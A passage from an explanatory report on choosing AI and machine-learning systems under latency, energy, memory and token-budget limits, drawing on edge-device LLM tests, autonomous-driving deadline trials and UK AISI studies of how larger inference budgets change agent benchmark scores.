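| catch22+ridge | 0.371 | 1.976 ms | unreliable | 46,883 µJ |

All eight models met the deadline, so it eliminated none of them. Even the slowest was about 20 times faster than necessary. LightGBM was the most accurate, the fastest and the cheapest to run, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would also have chosen it.

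This weakens the paper's main claim that ranking by accuracy alone can put a model first that nobody can deploy. No model in the experiment was too slow to deploy, and the team set no energy limit. CNN-1D, which used over three times as much energy as LightGBM, would come first on accuracy only if the comparison left out LightGBM, as a benchmark of neural networks would.

The 20-fold margin would also be smaller on a phone, because the team ran the models on an isolated 36-core server processor. A phone's processor is slower and runs other programs at the same time.

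The energy results depended heavily on the method of measurement. CNN-1D used 10.4 times as much energy as LightGBM when the models made predictions continuously, but only 3.3 times as much when there were pauses between bursts, as there would be on a phone. The gap narrowed because the processor also uses energy while it waits, which adds proportionally more to the total for a model that needs very little energy to make predictions.

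Even in the test with pauses, the processor was much busier than a phone's would be. It made 50 predictions in a row and then paused for 10 milliseconds, whereas a phone would make one prediction and wait for more than 38 milliseconds. Because the measurements include idle time, realistic pauses would probably reduce the advantage further. The measurements are also coarse. Bothe and colleagues estimated power from processor use every 50 milliseconds, and LightGBM finishes one pass through the schedule in less than a quarter of a second, so each pass yields four or five readings.

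Computing LightGBM's input features took 44 percent of its total time, so timing only the model would have made it look almost twice as fast. For MiniRocket, nearly all the time went into transforming the data before the final classification. MLPerf Inference instead leaves preprocessing untimed because no version of it is fair to every entrant. A device with its own camera can deliver images in the ideal format, but a server that receives JPEG files from the internet can't. Leaving out preprocessing is reasonable for comparing chips, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a product meets its deadline has to time everything the user waits for.

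### When a broken run looks like a weak model

A faulty setup can also make a system fail a test. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) describe running into this problem while choosing a model for a drone's onboard computer. They used a Mac to test 24 model configurations on UAVBench, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions. Their first compressed version of Google's Gemma model produced invalid numbers inside the network on all six requests they checked. A model with this fault can still output something that looks like an answer, so Gemma's score would have made it look bad at the task. After they redid the conversion, Gemma scored 70.20 percent, the highest of the 20 configurations that generate text.

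Scoring rules can cause a similar problem. The smallest model, SmolLM2 135M, scored 5.05 percent when the team accepted only a single letter as an answer, and 13.50 percent when a program searched its output for a letter. Random guessing would score 14.29 percent. The model did no better than chance under either rule, but the stricter score was so far below chance mainly because the model didn't follow the format.

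Michelson and colleagues recommend checking runs before comparing them. The evaluator first fixes the questions, token limits and scoring rules, then confirms that each run is numerically valid and fits the resource budget, and only then looks at accuracy. The evaluator uses the local results to pick a few candidates, builds a faithful version of each on the target device, and repeats the numerical checks there before measuring accuracy and speed.

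The team tried this with a Qualcomm RB3, a small board for robots. Two models completed the full test on both machines:

| Model | Accuracy on Mac | Accuracy on board | Median time on Mac | Median time on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.10% | 41.05% | 0.31 s | 3.98 s |
| LFM2 2.6B | 69.30% | 68.30% | 0.53 s | 6.34 s |

The ranking stayed the same, but this is weak evidence because there were only two models and they were 28 points apart. LFM2's answers differed between the two machines on 224 of 1,999 questions, although the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The team retested 20 of the changed answers and each came out the same way every time, so the changes were not random.

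The times per question are a stronger reason to test on the target device, and *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* also used on-board latency. H2O Lightning 4B was the most accurate model on the Mac, at 77.65 percent. It took about a second per question there but 16.8 seconds on the board, so it would have failed if the drone needed a decision within 10 seconds.

Three other promising models never answered a question on the board, and none of them failed for lack of total memory. Two failed because of software problems, and the team stopped the third, Liquid d1, because of a rule it had set in advance. Under that rule, the converted model's probabilities could differ from the original's by no more than 0.001, and the largest difference was 0.00207. Liquid d1 still gave the same answers as before on all ten pilot questions. H2O also failed its first probability check, which had a looser tolerance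 of 0.01, but the team still ran it on 100 questions as a diagnostic. On one question, a probability differed by 0.17 between the Mac and the board.

H2O ran only with a workaround. The board had about 5.25 gigabytes of memory, but its software limited each allocation to 256 megabytes, and one part of the model needed 497. That part had to run on the main processor instead of the GPU. A gate based on total memory would not have detected this problem.

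### Borderline results

A system whose measured latency is close to the limit may fall on either side of it in the next run. For example, one entry in Waymo's 2D contest was only about a millisecond inside the limit. If an evaluator compares a single measurement with the limit, whether such a system passes is partly due to chance.

A better rule is to use the sampling formula to check whether the whole confidence interval falls below the limit. Suppose at most 1 percent of answers may be late, and 90 of 10,000 are. The observed share is 0.9 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 1.09 percent, which includes the limit, so the result is undecided. If 900 of 100,000 are late, the interval narrows to between 0.84 and 0.96 percent, and the system passes. When the result is undecided, the evaluator can either test more or apply a rule, set in advance, for whether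 such systems pass. It makes sense to pass an undecided system for email suggestions, but the developer of software that controls a car's brakes should have to show that it is fast enough.

This interval covers only the variation within one run. Latency can also change between runs, for example with temperature or with other programs on the machine. IETF's *AI Inference Fabric Benchmarking* (2026), a draft on testing the networks that connect AI hardware, sets a minimum of 20 trials per configuration, each at least 60 seconds long. Michelson and colleagues timed each of their two models in six rounds of 100 questions, restarting the program before each round and waiting for the board's GPU to cool to 50 degrees. The medians differed by only a few milliseconds between rounds. Starting each round at the same temperature makes the measurement repeatable, but a drone can't wait for its computer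 to cool during flight.

### Predicting latency instead of measuring it

Testing every candidate on every device is slow, so some researchers try to predict latency instead. The crudest method is to scale up the time from another machine. The two models in the table above were 12.7 and 12.1 times slower on the board than on the Mac. Applying those factors to H2O gives about 12 seconds, well short of the 16.8 it actually took. With a limit of 15 seconds, the prediction would have let through a model that was too slow.

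*Transferable Latency Prediction for Fast LLM Screening on Heterogeneous Edge Devices*, published in July 2026, describes a more sophisticated predictor. It uses facts about the model, device and prompt, and live measurements such as processor use and temperature. When the researchers trained and tested it on the same phone, its predictions of total latency were off by an average of 12 percent on Google's Pixel 8 and 6 percent on the Pixel 8 Pro. On the Pixel 8 Pro, a simpler version without the live measurements was slightly more accurate.

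Predicting across phones was much harder. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A predictor trained on the Pixel 8 had an R² of −28.2 on the Pixel 8 Pro, with an average error of 6.8 seconds. After calibration with 20 measurements from the Pixel 8 Pro, its R² rose to 0.408 and its average error fell to 0.66 seconds, or 32 percent. In the other direction, calibration with 6 measurements raised R² from −0.974 to 0.940, though the average error was still 18 percent.

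The test of screening itself was tiny. In one direction, the predictor kept two of three candidate models, and in the other it kept one of two. It kept the best feasible model both times, but picking the same number at random would have done so one time in three (2/3 × 1/2). It also ranked the wrong model first in one of the two directions. The researchers also report that the best model was among the top three, but this is guaranteed when there are only three candidates.

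Parameter count does not reliably predict response time either. On a desktop GPU, the same researchers measured an average of 1.42 seconds per request for SmolLM2-360M and 1.01 seconds for the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

Prediction can still save work if the evaluator uses it only to drop candidates that are far too slow. When predictions are off by 32 percent on average, a model predicted to take five times the limit is probably not worth measuring, but one predicted to exceed it by 20 percent is. The evaluator should be lenient at this stage, because a slow model that gets through will be caught when it is measured, but a model rejected by mistake will never be measured, so nobody will notice the error.

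Prediction errors matter less when directing traffic than when screening models, where an error can remove the best model before anyone has tested it. Gateway API Inference Extension's *Latency-Based Request Scheduling* describes software that predicts how quickly each available server would answer a request and sends it to the one with the fastest predicted time, so a wrong prediction means one slower answer.

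## When filtering first selects the right system

Let C be the set of candidate systems and P(c) the performance of candidate c. The selection rule has two steps:

G = {c in C : c passes every gate}

ĉ = the candidate in G with the highest P(c)

G is the feasible set and ĉ is the system the evaluator selects. This rule follows from Ng's advice to set thresholds for every measure but one, and engineers who run language models also use it. *AFD-Ledger* (Qiu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of spreading a large model over many GPUs. It scores each layout by the highest throughput it can reach while keeping the time per output token within a limit.

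The rule selects the right system if every system outside G is useless and P ranks the systems inside G by their real value. In practice, a system that is slightly too slow usually has some value, and benchmark rankings are imperfect. Filtering first can still be the better policy, depending on how large these two errors are.

### The condition for filtering first

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, by researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, gives a condition under which filtering beats picking the top score. It uses the risk R(c), which is the expected loss from using system c, for example through collisions, so lower is better. The researchers make two assumptions:

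- Every candidate that fails a gate has a risk of at least R_gate.
- The selected candidate's risk is at most ε above R_best, the lowest risk in the feasible set. This allows for ranking mistakes.

Suppose that c_score, the candidate with the top benchmark score, fails a gate. If R_gate > R_best + ε, then

R(ĉ) ≤ R_best + ε < R_gate ≤ R(c_score)

The first step follows from the assumption about ranking mistakes, the second from the condition, and the third from the fact that c_score failed a gate. The selected system therefore has a lower risk than the top scorer. For example, suppose the best feasible system crashes on 5 percent of trips and a ranking mistake adds at most 3 points. Filtering first is better if systems that fail a gate crash on at least 20 percent of trips. If they might crash on only 6 percent, the inequality does not guarantee that the selected system has a lower risk.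 If every candidate passes the gates, filtering does not change which system is selected.

The case for filtering first depends almost entirely on the premise that using an unfit system does more harm than misranking fit ones. The researchers call this premise "the one value judgment the framework makes". They support it by comparing collisions on 80 to 90 percent of simulated routes with ranking mistakes of 0.18 to 0.48 points on a 100-point driving benchmark. The units differ, so the comparison is informal, but the gap looks large.

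The premise is also stronger than it needs to be. It covers every candidate that fails, including one that misses the limit by a millisecond, which is usually about as risky as one that barely passes. The last step of the inequality uses only the risk of c_score, so an evaluator can skip R_gate and ask how badly the top scorer would do if someone used it.

### Driving against a deadline in simulation

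The collision figures come from SimLingo, a leading model on Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs driving models in a simulator. SimLingo took a median of 598 milliseconds per plan in the laboratory. The researchers gave it a deadline of 500 milliseconds, and whenever a plan was late, the simulated car repeated its last steering and speed command. They drove five routes on each map, two or three times each:

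| Map | Routes with a collision, no deadline | Routes with a collision, 500 ms deadline | Route length covered, no deadline | Route length covered, 500 ms deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 13, clear | 0% | 80% | 100% | 48% |
| Town 3, clear | 7% | 80% | 84% | 48% |
| Town 12, fog | 27% | 90% | 88% | 58% |

TCP, an older and much faster model that takes 63 milliseconds, completed as much of its routes as before. ORION, which takes 1,020 milliseconds, missed every deadline and never left the start. Under a stricter deadline of 200 milliseconds, SimLingo didn't move either, so it had no collisions. An evaluator who counted only collisions would conclude that the stricter deadline made SimLingo safer.

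In another test, the researchers froze the camera picture in random bursts of up to 1 or 3 seconds, while the model kept planning with current speed and position. SimLingo still had no collisions, and the other models' collision rates rose only slightly or not at all. The harm in the earlier test therefore came mostly from holding an old steering command as the road changed, rather than from using old images. A car that keeps following its last plan and corrects for its current position can tolerate more delay, so the premise about unfit systems may hold for one car and fail for another that runs the same model at the same speed. The 80 to 90 percent figure applies to a car that handles delay badly.

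### Four sets of requirements

The researchers defined four deployment profiles by combining two camera setups (a front camera only or a full set) with two deadlines (150 milliseconds or 1.2 seconds). They used the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores planned routes on recorded drives.

The top scorer broke the latency limit only in the two profiles with a 150-millisecond deadline. With the full set of cameras, it scored 3.45 points more than the best feasible model, so picking by score alone would have selected a model that was too slow. With only a front camera, no model qualified, because every model that was fast enough needed three cameras. In the two profiles with a 1.2-second deadline, filtering first and picking by score gave the same result.

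The two methods disagreed in half of the profiles the researchers chose. The comparison doesn't test whether filtering leads to better driving, because a procedure that enforces a limit can't break it.

Their conclusion that latency should be used as a gate and not in the ranking has weaker support. They trained a predictor to choose models based on how the models responded to altered images. Without gates, adding latency to the predictor raised its average loss from 0.48 to 1.29 benchmark points, but this average covers only four selections. With the gates applied first, adding latency reduced the loss from 1.69 points to zero in one profile and made almost no difference in the other two. Latency may therefore still help rank systems that have passed the gates.

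### The trial on a van

The researchers then tried the procedure on a full-size electric van with a safety driver. The route was 143 metres long, with a straight section and a right turn, and the van drove at up to 4 metres per second. Its controller followed the newest plan and corrected for the van's current position. The 95th percentile of end-to-end latency, measured from the newest camera frame to the finished plan, had to be within 1.2 seconds.

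| Model | Benchmark score | 95th-percentile latency | Passes | Trips finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 91.22 | 1.580 s | no | 0 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.42 | 1.204 s | no | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 90.30 | 1.007 s | yes | 4 of 5 |
| LTF | 84.14 | 0.772 s | yes | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | none | 0.884 s | yes | 5 of 5 |

An evaluator choosing by score would have picked DriveVA, which finished none of its trips. The filter-first rule selected DriveVLA-W0, which finished four. If the two models were equally good, there would be only about a 1 in 42 chance that all four successes in their ten combined trips came from DriveVLA-W0, so the result is good evidence that the rule picked the better model.

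It is much weaker evidence that lateness caused the failures. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by 4 milliseconds, which the researchers agree is too little to explain five failed trips. Even that miss is uncertain, because only 38 of its 562 plans (6.8 percent) took longer than 1.2 seconds. The limit allows 5 percent, which falls within the 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.7 to 8.8 percent.

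The researchers also deliberately delayed LTF's plans. With an extra 0.5 seconds, the van finished all three trips smoothly. With an extra 1.0 seconds, or about 1.8 seconds of total latency, it still finished all three, but the steering became jerky. With an extra 2.0 seconds, it made two trips and left its lane on both. The researchers concluded that the 1.2-second deadline was conservative for this route and speed.

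This also casts doubt on whether DriveVA is the clear case they consider it to be of a model that was too slow. In earlier, slower runs with DriveVA, the image behind the current plan was a median of 2.26 seconds old. LTF with the extra second used slightly older images, with a median age of 2.34 seconds, and still finished every trip. The safety driver took over from DriveVA seven times in those earlier runs. A rater who didn't know which controller was in use attributed one takeover to an old command, four to errors in the plan and two to outside causes. DriveVA probably failed mainly because it planned this route badly.

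The selection was also sensitive to the deadline. With a deadline of 1.21 seconds, ReCogDrive would have passed and won on its score, even though it finished none of its trips.

Ranking the feasible systems by benchmark score also caused problems. LTF finished one more trip than DriveVLA-W0 despite scoring six points less, and the safety driver noted that LTF stayed further from the edge of the road. Five trips each are too few to show which is better. But when the researchers trained LTF further on local recordings, its average error on a held-out drive fell from 1.12 metres to between 0.84 and 0.88, yet it then drifted out of its lane on both road trips. For this reason, they require a road test before release. Without one, choosing by benchmark score among the systems that pass the gate can still lead to a bad choice.

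### Which gate to check first

The order in which the evaluator applies the gates doesn't change the feasible set, but it does change how much work the evaluation takes. Singh and colleagues recommend checking memory first, because an engineer can work out whether a model fits from its size and number format, without running it. Accuracy comes next, because it takes only one run over a test set. Latency and energy come last, because measuring them requires the target hardware under realistic load. In their example, memory and accuracy eliminate 35 of 50 candidates, leaving 15 to profile on the device. They write that this approach can cut hardware measurements by an order of magnitude, though in the example it cuts them by 70 percent.

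Another example covers 11 combinations of image-recognition model and software framework on a small Nvidia computer. It requires at least 73 percent accuracy, with latency of at most 10 milliseconds and energy use of at most 0.25 joules. The accuracy requirement eliminates five combinations, including every version of MobileNetV2, the fastest of the three models. The other six all meet the latency and energy limits, which take more resources to check.

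The same data show a risk in the accuracy run, the less resource-intensive check. Singh and colleagues advise that any compatible hardware will do for this run, but ResNet-152 scored 76.6 percent under one framework and 72.0 percent under two others. An engineer who measured its accuracy once, under one of the lower-scoring frameworks, would have discarded a version that meets every requirement.

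Checking the cheapest gate first isn't always best either, because a cheap check that rejects almost nothing saves little. Suppose that check 1 costs k₁ and rejects a share r₁ of candidates, that check 2 costs k₂ and rejects r₂, and that the two are independent. The expected cost per candidate is k₁ + (1 − r₁)k₂ with check 1 first and k₂ + (1 − r₂)k₁ with check 2 first. Check 1 should come first if

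k₁/r₁ < k₂/r₂

For example, suppose an accuracy run takes 10 minutes, and a latency test takes 60 minutes and rejects 90 percent of candidates. If the accuracy run rejects 20 percent, it should come first, because testing then averages 58 minutes per candidate instead of 61. If it rejects only 10 percent, the latency test should come first, because that order averages 61 minutes instead of 64.

In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, checking latency took less GPU time than checking performance. Reading the sensor requirements of 13 configurations took one person an afternoon, and timing 12 of them took 32 minutes of GPU time in total. Reproducing a benchmark score took up to a day of GPU time per model. The researchers therefore applied the gates first and rejected one model because its documentation listed a memory requirement of 70 gigabytes, more than their GPU had.

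They also used computing time alone as an easy measurement that can rule a model out but can't show that it is fast enough. A model that takes 4.1 seconds to compute a plan can't meet a 1.2-second deadline. DriveVA's computing time was 1.03 seconds, but camera processing and other steps added nearly half a second, which put the total over the deadline.

### Objections to a hard limit

A gate discards near misses. If the limit is 70 milliseconds, it rejects a system that takes 71 and keeps one that takes 69, even if the slower system is far more accurate. This is reasonable when the limit is a real deadline, such as the last moment a sorting arm can start to swing. When the harm grows gradually, as it did on the van, the objection is sound, and an evaluator should look at near misses individually before discarding them.

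The evaluator may then raise the limit until a favourite passes. The Wisconsin researchers' rule is "Never widen a gate to obtain a selection". They allow a new deadline only if the evaluator sets it without regard to the candidates' measured latencies and then tests it on the vehicle. Even a well-founded change can lead to the wrong selection. LTF's trips with an extra second of delay suggest that 1.8 seconds would be acceptable, but DriveVA would have passed and won with that deadline. The stricter limit happened to remove two models that probably had other weaknesses. With a looser limit, only the road test would have caught those models.

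If no candidate passes, the researchers return an empty result and list the gates that each candidate failed. In the profile with a front camera and a 150-millisecond deadline, the owner can use this list to see what to change. Adding cameras would let the fast models pass, and a controller that tolerates older plans might let the slow ones pass. The owner could miss these options if the researchers just picked the least bad candidate.

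Another objection is that engineers can often speed up a slow system, for example by moving it to another software framework. Evaluators can address this by letting the repaired system enter again as a new candidate. This worked in two cases on the van. Its factory front camera had too narrow a view for every model that uses images, but six models passed the camera requirements after the researchers added a wide-angle camera. ReCogDrive's median computing time fell from 1.33 seconds with all of the van's usual programs running to 0.74 seconds when the researchers closed the display tools.

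Repairs can also fail, so an evaluator shouldn't pass a system on the assumption that it can be repaired. The researchers tried three versions of a program that lets a car keep driving while the model plans. Two failed before finishing a route, and the third collided on every route. Further training left one model's computing time almost unchanged and made another model 13 percent slower.

Hardware also improves, so a rejection can go out of date. Singh and colleagues recommend repeating the selection when the hardware, model or workload changes. Small improvements can matter a lot if they bring a system within a limit. Qiu and colleagues modelled a DeepSeek language model with its two main parts on separate groups of GPUs, and found that a hardware improvement that made a new layout possible raised throughput by a factor of 19.59. This figure is calculated, though their method came within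 10 percent of measurements on three real deployments of another model. Evaluators should keep the measured values as well as the verdicts, because a "fail" alone doesn't show whether a 20 percent faster chip would be enough.

Entrants tune their systems to the threshold, as the teams in Waymo's contests did with 70 milliseconds. With a system limit this is mostly good, since the aim is to get systems that are fast enough. It becomes a problem when a system meets the limit only under test conditions. *DaDe* (2022) describes this weakness in StreamYOLO, an object detector built to finish within one camera frame and predict what the next frame will show. If processing takes longer than one frame, StreamYOLO still predicts only one frame ahead, and its performance can collapse. Testing under realistic load with occasional delays would expose this. Publishing latencies along with the verdicts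 also gives teams some credit for staying well within the limit.

### A price on every millisecond

An evaluator could avoid the hard limit by subtracting a penalty for latency from accuracy. Consider three invented systems: A is 90 percent accurate and takes 20 milliseconds, B is 91 percent accurate and takes 60, and C is 96 percent accurate and takes 100. If each millisecond costs λ percentage points, the scores are:

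| λ | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 95.0 | C |
| 0.05 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | C |
| 0.075 | 88.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | A and C tie |
| 0.1 | 88.0 | 85.0 | 86.0 | A |
| 0.2 | 86.0 | 79.0 | 76.0 | A |

No value of λ gives B the highest score. B beats A only if 91 − 60λ > 90 − 20λ, which requires λ below 0.025, and it beats C only if 91 − 60λ > 96 − 100λ, which requires λ above 0.125. On a graph of accuracy against latency, the straight line from A to C passes through 93 percent at 60 milliseconds. B lies 2 points below that line, and a linear penalty can never select a system below such a line.

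A gate at 70 milliseconds selects B, because C is too slow and B is more accurate than A. B is the right choice if answers are worthless after 70 milliseconds, although no linear penalty would select it. But if each millisecond costs the same, as it might when a company pays for computing time, B is never best and the gate selects the wrong system.

An evaluator can also combine the two by applying no penalty up to 70 milliseconds and a steep one after that. At half a point per extra millisecond, C scores 81 and B wins with 91. If C took 72 milliseconds instead of 100, it would score 95 and win, although it would still fail a strict 70-millisecond limit. This method avoids rejecting a system for narrowly missing the limit, but the evaluator has to choose both a limit and a penalty.

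The van trial contains a real case like B. On score and latency, ReCogDrive lies below the line from DriveVLA-W0 to DriveVA, so no linear penalty would select it. A deadline between 1.204 and 1.58 seconds would have selected it, even though it finished none of its trips. Any penalty between about 1.6 and 26 benchmark points per second would have selected DriveVLA-W0. A penalty would therefore have been less fragile here than a gate, which excluded ReCogDrive by only 4 milliseconds. But the researchers would have had to set the penalty rate in advance, which is as hard here as with Ng's combined formula.

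Singh and colleagues use a weighted index, but only after the gates. It multiplies accuracy by throughput and divides by power and memory, with a weight on each. They try to prove that a system can't rank below another that it matches or beats on accuracy, latency, memory and energy, but the proof fails because the index uses throughput and power instead of latency and energy. In their own data, the image model Swin-T is equally accurate under the frameworks TVM and PyTorch, and TVM has lower latency and uses less energy per image. If both use the same memory and all weights are equal, the index scores PyTorch about 22 percent higher because of its greater throughput. Their full procedure avoids this mistake because it removes such dominated systems before computing the index.

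### Publishing the trade-off curve

A, B and C are all on the trade-off curve because, compared with any other system, each is either faster or more accurate. The best system under a latency limit is the most accurate one that is fast enough, so it is always on the curve. It is A for limits from 20 to just under 60 milliseconds, B from 60 to just under 100, and C from 100 upwards. An organiser who doesn't know how people will use a system can publish the curve and let them apply their own limits.

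The curve also shows how much accuracy depends on the limit. Raising the limit from 59 to 60 milliseconds gains 1 point of accuracy, while raising it from 99 to 100 gains 5. An evaluator with a limit of 99 milliseconds should therefore check whether that is the most users will accept.

But a curve may eliminate very little. Among the four scored models in the van trial, each slower model has a higher score, so all four are on the curve, including the two that never finished a trip. Someone still has to decide how much delay is acceptable in the van.

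### Counting lateness as error

For some tasks, an evaluator can directly measure how much delay harms a system's performance. The world changes while a detector processes an image, so a detector that takes 200 milliseconds to find a car reports where the car was 200 milliseconds ago. An ordinary test compares this position with the original image and counts it as correct, but Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, compare it with where the car is when the detector finishes.

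Their benchmark plays a video in real time while the detector keeps updating its latest answer. At each time tᵢ for which the true positions are known, the benchmark takes the most recent answer that was finished before tᵢ and compares it with the truth at tᵢ:

streaming loss = L(truth at tᵢ, latest answer finished before tᵢ), over all i

L is the usual error measure for the task. It has no deadline and no penalty per millisecond, so a late answer loses accuracy only to the extent that the scene has changed.

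On street videos at 30 frames per second, average precision fell from 38.0 in the ordinary test to 6.2. It recovered to 17.8 when Li and colleagues added tracking, movement prediction and better scheduling. In a simulation with unlimited GPUs it rose only to 20.3, because each detection still took time. They also found that a setting between the fastest and the most accurate gave the best result. An evaluator would otherwise have had to choose a limit or a price to find that setting.

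Better scheduling sometimes meant waiting for a new frame. Suppose frames arrive every 33 milliseconds and detection takes 50. A detector that starts with the first frame finishes at 50 milliseconds, when the newest frame is 17 milliseconds old. If it starts on that frame immediately, the frame will be 67 milliseconds old when detection finishes. If it waits 17 milliseconds for the next frame, that frame will be only 50 milliseconds old when detection finishes.

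Li and colleagues argue that a hard real-time requirement is too strict, and that an algorithm should be allowed to take longer than one frame if it can still describe the present well. The van trial supports this, since LTF finished its trips even though its plans arrived well after the deadline.

Streaming accuracy can also select a system like B, because accuracy can drop suddenly as delay increases. Detection benchmarks usually count a box as correct only if it overlaps the object by a minimum amount, and a slightly longer delay can push the overlap below that minimum. If each millisecond of delay reduced accuracy by the same amount, streaming accuracy would work like a linear penalty and B would never win.

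*Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) points out that the task becomes much easier for a detector that finishes within one frame, because it only has to predict the next one. At 30 frames per second, detectors that take 10 and 30 milliseconds both have an answer ready for the next frame, so the benchmark cannot distinguish their speeds. A detector that takes 40 milliseconds misses that frame. The score therefore has a step at 33 milliseconds, set by the camera's frame rate and the times at which the benchmark checks the answers.

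The results also depend on the hardware. Li and colleagues can simulate other hardware by assigning a running time to each part of the system, and *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lets evaluators adjust the interval between inputs to the latency of their own platform. An average can also hide the situations where delay matters most. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) found that the driving context strongly affects streaming accuracy, so its method adjusts the system to the surroundings as it runs.

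The main limitation of a streaming score is that it penalises delay only when an old answer becomes wrong. A chatbot's answer to a maths problem is just as correct after 30 seconds as after one, so the score would not reflect the delay. The user still gets tired of waiting, and to account for that an evaluator has to choose a time limit or decide how heavily to penalise delay.

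## When the limit falls on the test

When a test budget ends an attempt early, the evaluator usually scores it as a failure. A language model that has written half of a correct proof gets the same score of zero as one whose proof was wrong from the start.

This matters most for agents, which are language models that work through a task over many turns. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, reads the result and then chooses the next one. Evaluators cap the tokens, turns, hours or money it may use. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), for example, each agent has 10 hours and 5 million tokens. Agents need such large budgets because the model takes in the conversation so far at every turn. With a history of 50,000 tokens, 100 turns add up to 5 million tokens of input, even if the agent writes only a line each time. (*Agent in a Bottle* softens this by counting text that the server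 has already processed at a tenth of the normal rate.)

Those agents can check how much of their budget is left, so in principle they could hand in a rough answer before it runs out. *BAGEN* (2026) tested how well five leading models estimate whether their remaining budget will be enough. The models were too optimistic and recognised late that an attempt was going to fail.

An attempt that succeeds within the budget would also have succeeded with a larger one, and some of the failed attempts might have too, so a budget-limited score is only a lower bound on what the system would score with more. Evaluators can check whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out by recording when each success came.

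### The cumulative success curve

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, did this in a large study published in June 2026. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit answers repeatedly during an attempt and noted how many tokens each model had used when it first reached its best score. For attempt i, let sᵢ be that best score, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise on most tasks, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens used by then. The curve for one attempt is

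Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the cumulative success curve is the average over all N attempts:

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ(t)

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task with a cap of 10 million tokens per attempt. One attempt succeeds after 0.4 million tokens, another after 2 million and a third after 6 million, and the other two fail. The curve of success rate against token use rises to 20 percent at 0.4 million tokens, 40 percent at 2 million and 60 percent at 6 million. An evaluator who set the cap at 1 million would have reported 20 percent.

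McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the curve is still rising at the end with

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where S is in percent. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget, and dividing by log₁₀ 2, about 0.301, converts it into points per tenfold increase. If a model scores 58 percent at 5 million tokens and 60 percent at 10 million, g is about 6.6. The researchers treat a curve as having levelled off when g is below 1.

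A very small gain is enough to exceed that threshold. One of their benchmarks has only 12 tasks, with five attempts per task in each version of the test, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, which makes g about 5.5. A curve that is "still rising" may therefore have very little left to gain.

The curve also cannot fall, because each attempt keeps its best score even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The curve is a lower bound on what a model can produce with more tokens, but it can overstate what a user would get from a model that must choose one final answer.

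### What happened when AISI raised the budgets

The study covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though no benchmark includes all of them. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge. AISI added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, one with ten models and the other with five.

The researchers describe their budgets as one to three orders of magnitude above the usual defaults. When a conversation grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary and continued. On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of those attempts, it learned after each submission whether the answer was correct. In the other five, it learned only that the answer had been saved.

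These are the average gains from raising the budget beyond the usual one. Where published budgets varied, the table starts from the highest. The last column divides each gain by the logarithm of the increase in budget, to make the rows comparable:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
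| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks almost as flat as SWE-Bench Pro in the fifth column only because the study raised TerminalBench's budget by little more than a third. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap. The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. Published budgets for SWE-Bench Pro range from about 473,000 tokens to 16 million, and an evaluator at the lower end could miss much more than 0.3 points. *More compute, more capability*, a later AISI post, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens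 improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent.

On two cybersecurity benchmarks, most models were still improving when they reached the token cap. The first has 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a cap of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still improving at that cap. The other two levelled off, the oldest probably because it got stuck early and the newest probably because it had already completed most of the attack.

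AISI had seen signs of this before. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests with the security company Irregular in which models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. But in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, another set of hacking exercises, and often used up its tokens without getting closer to a solution.

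### Newer models gain more

A fixed budget can also hide how much newer models have improved. In the AISI study, newer models usually scored higher at the largest budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They did not always need fewer tokens.

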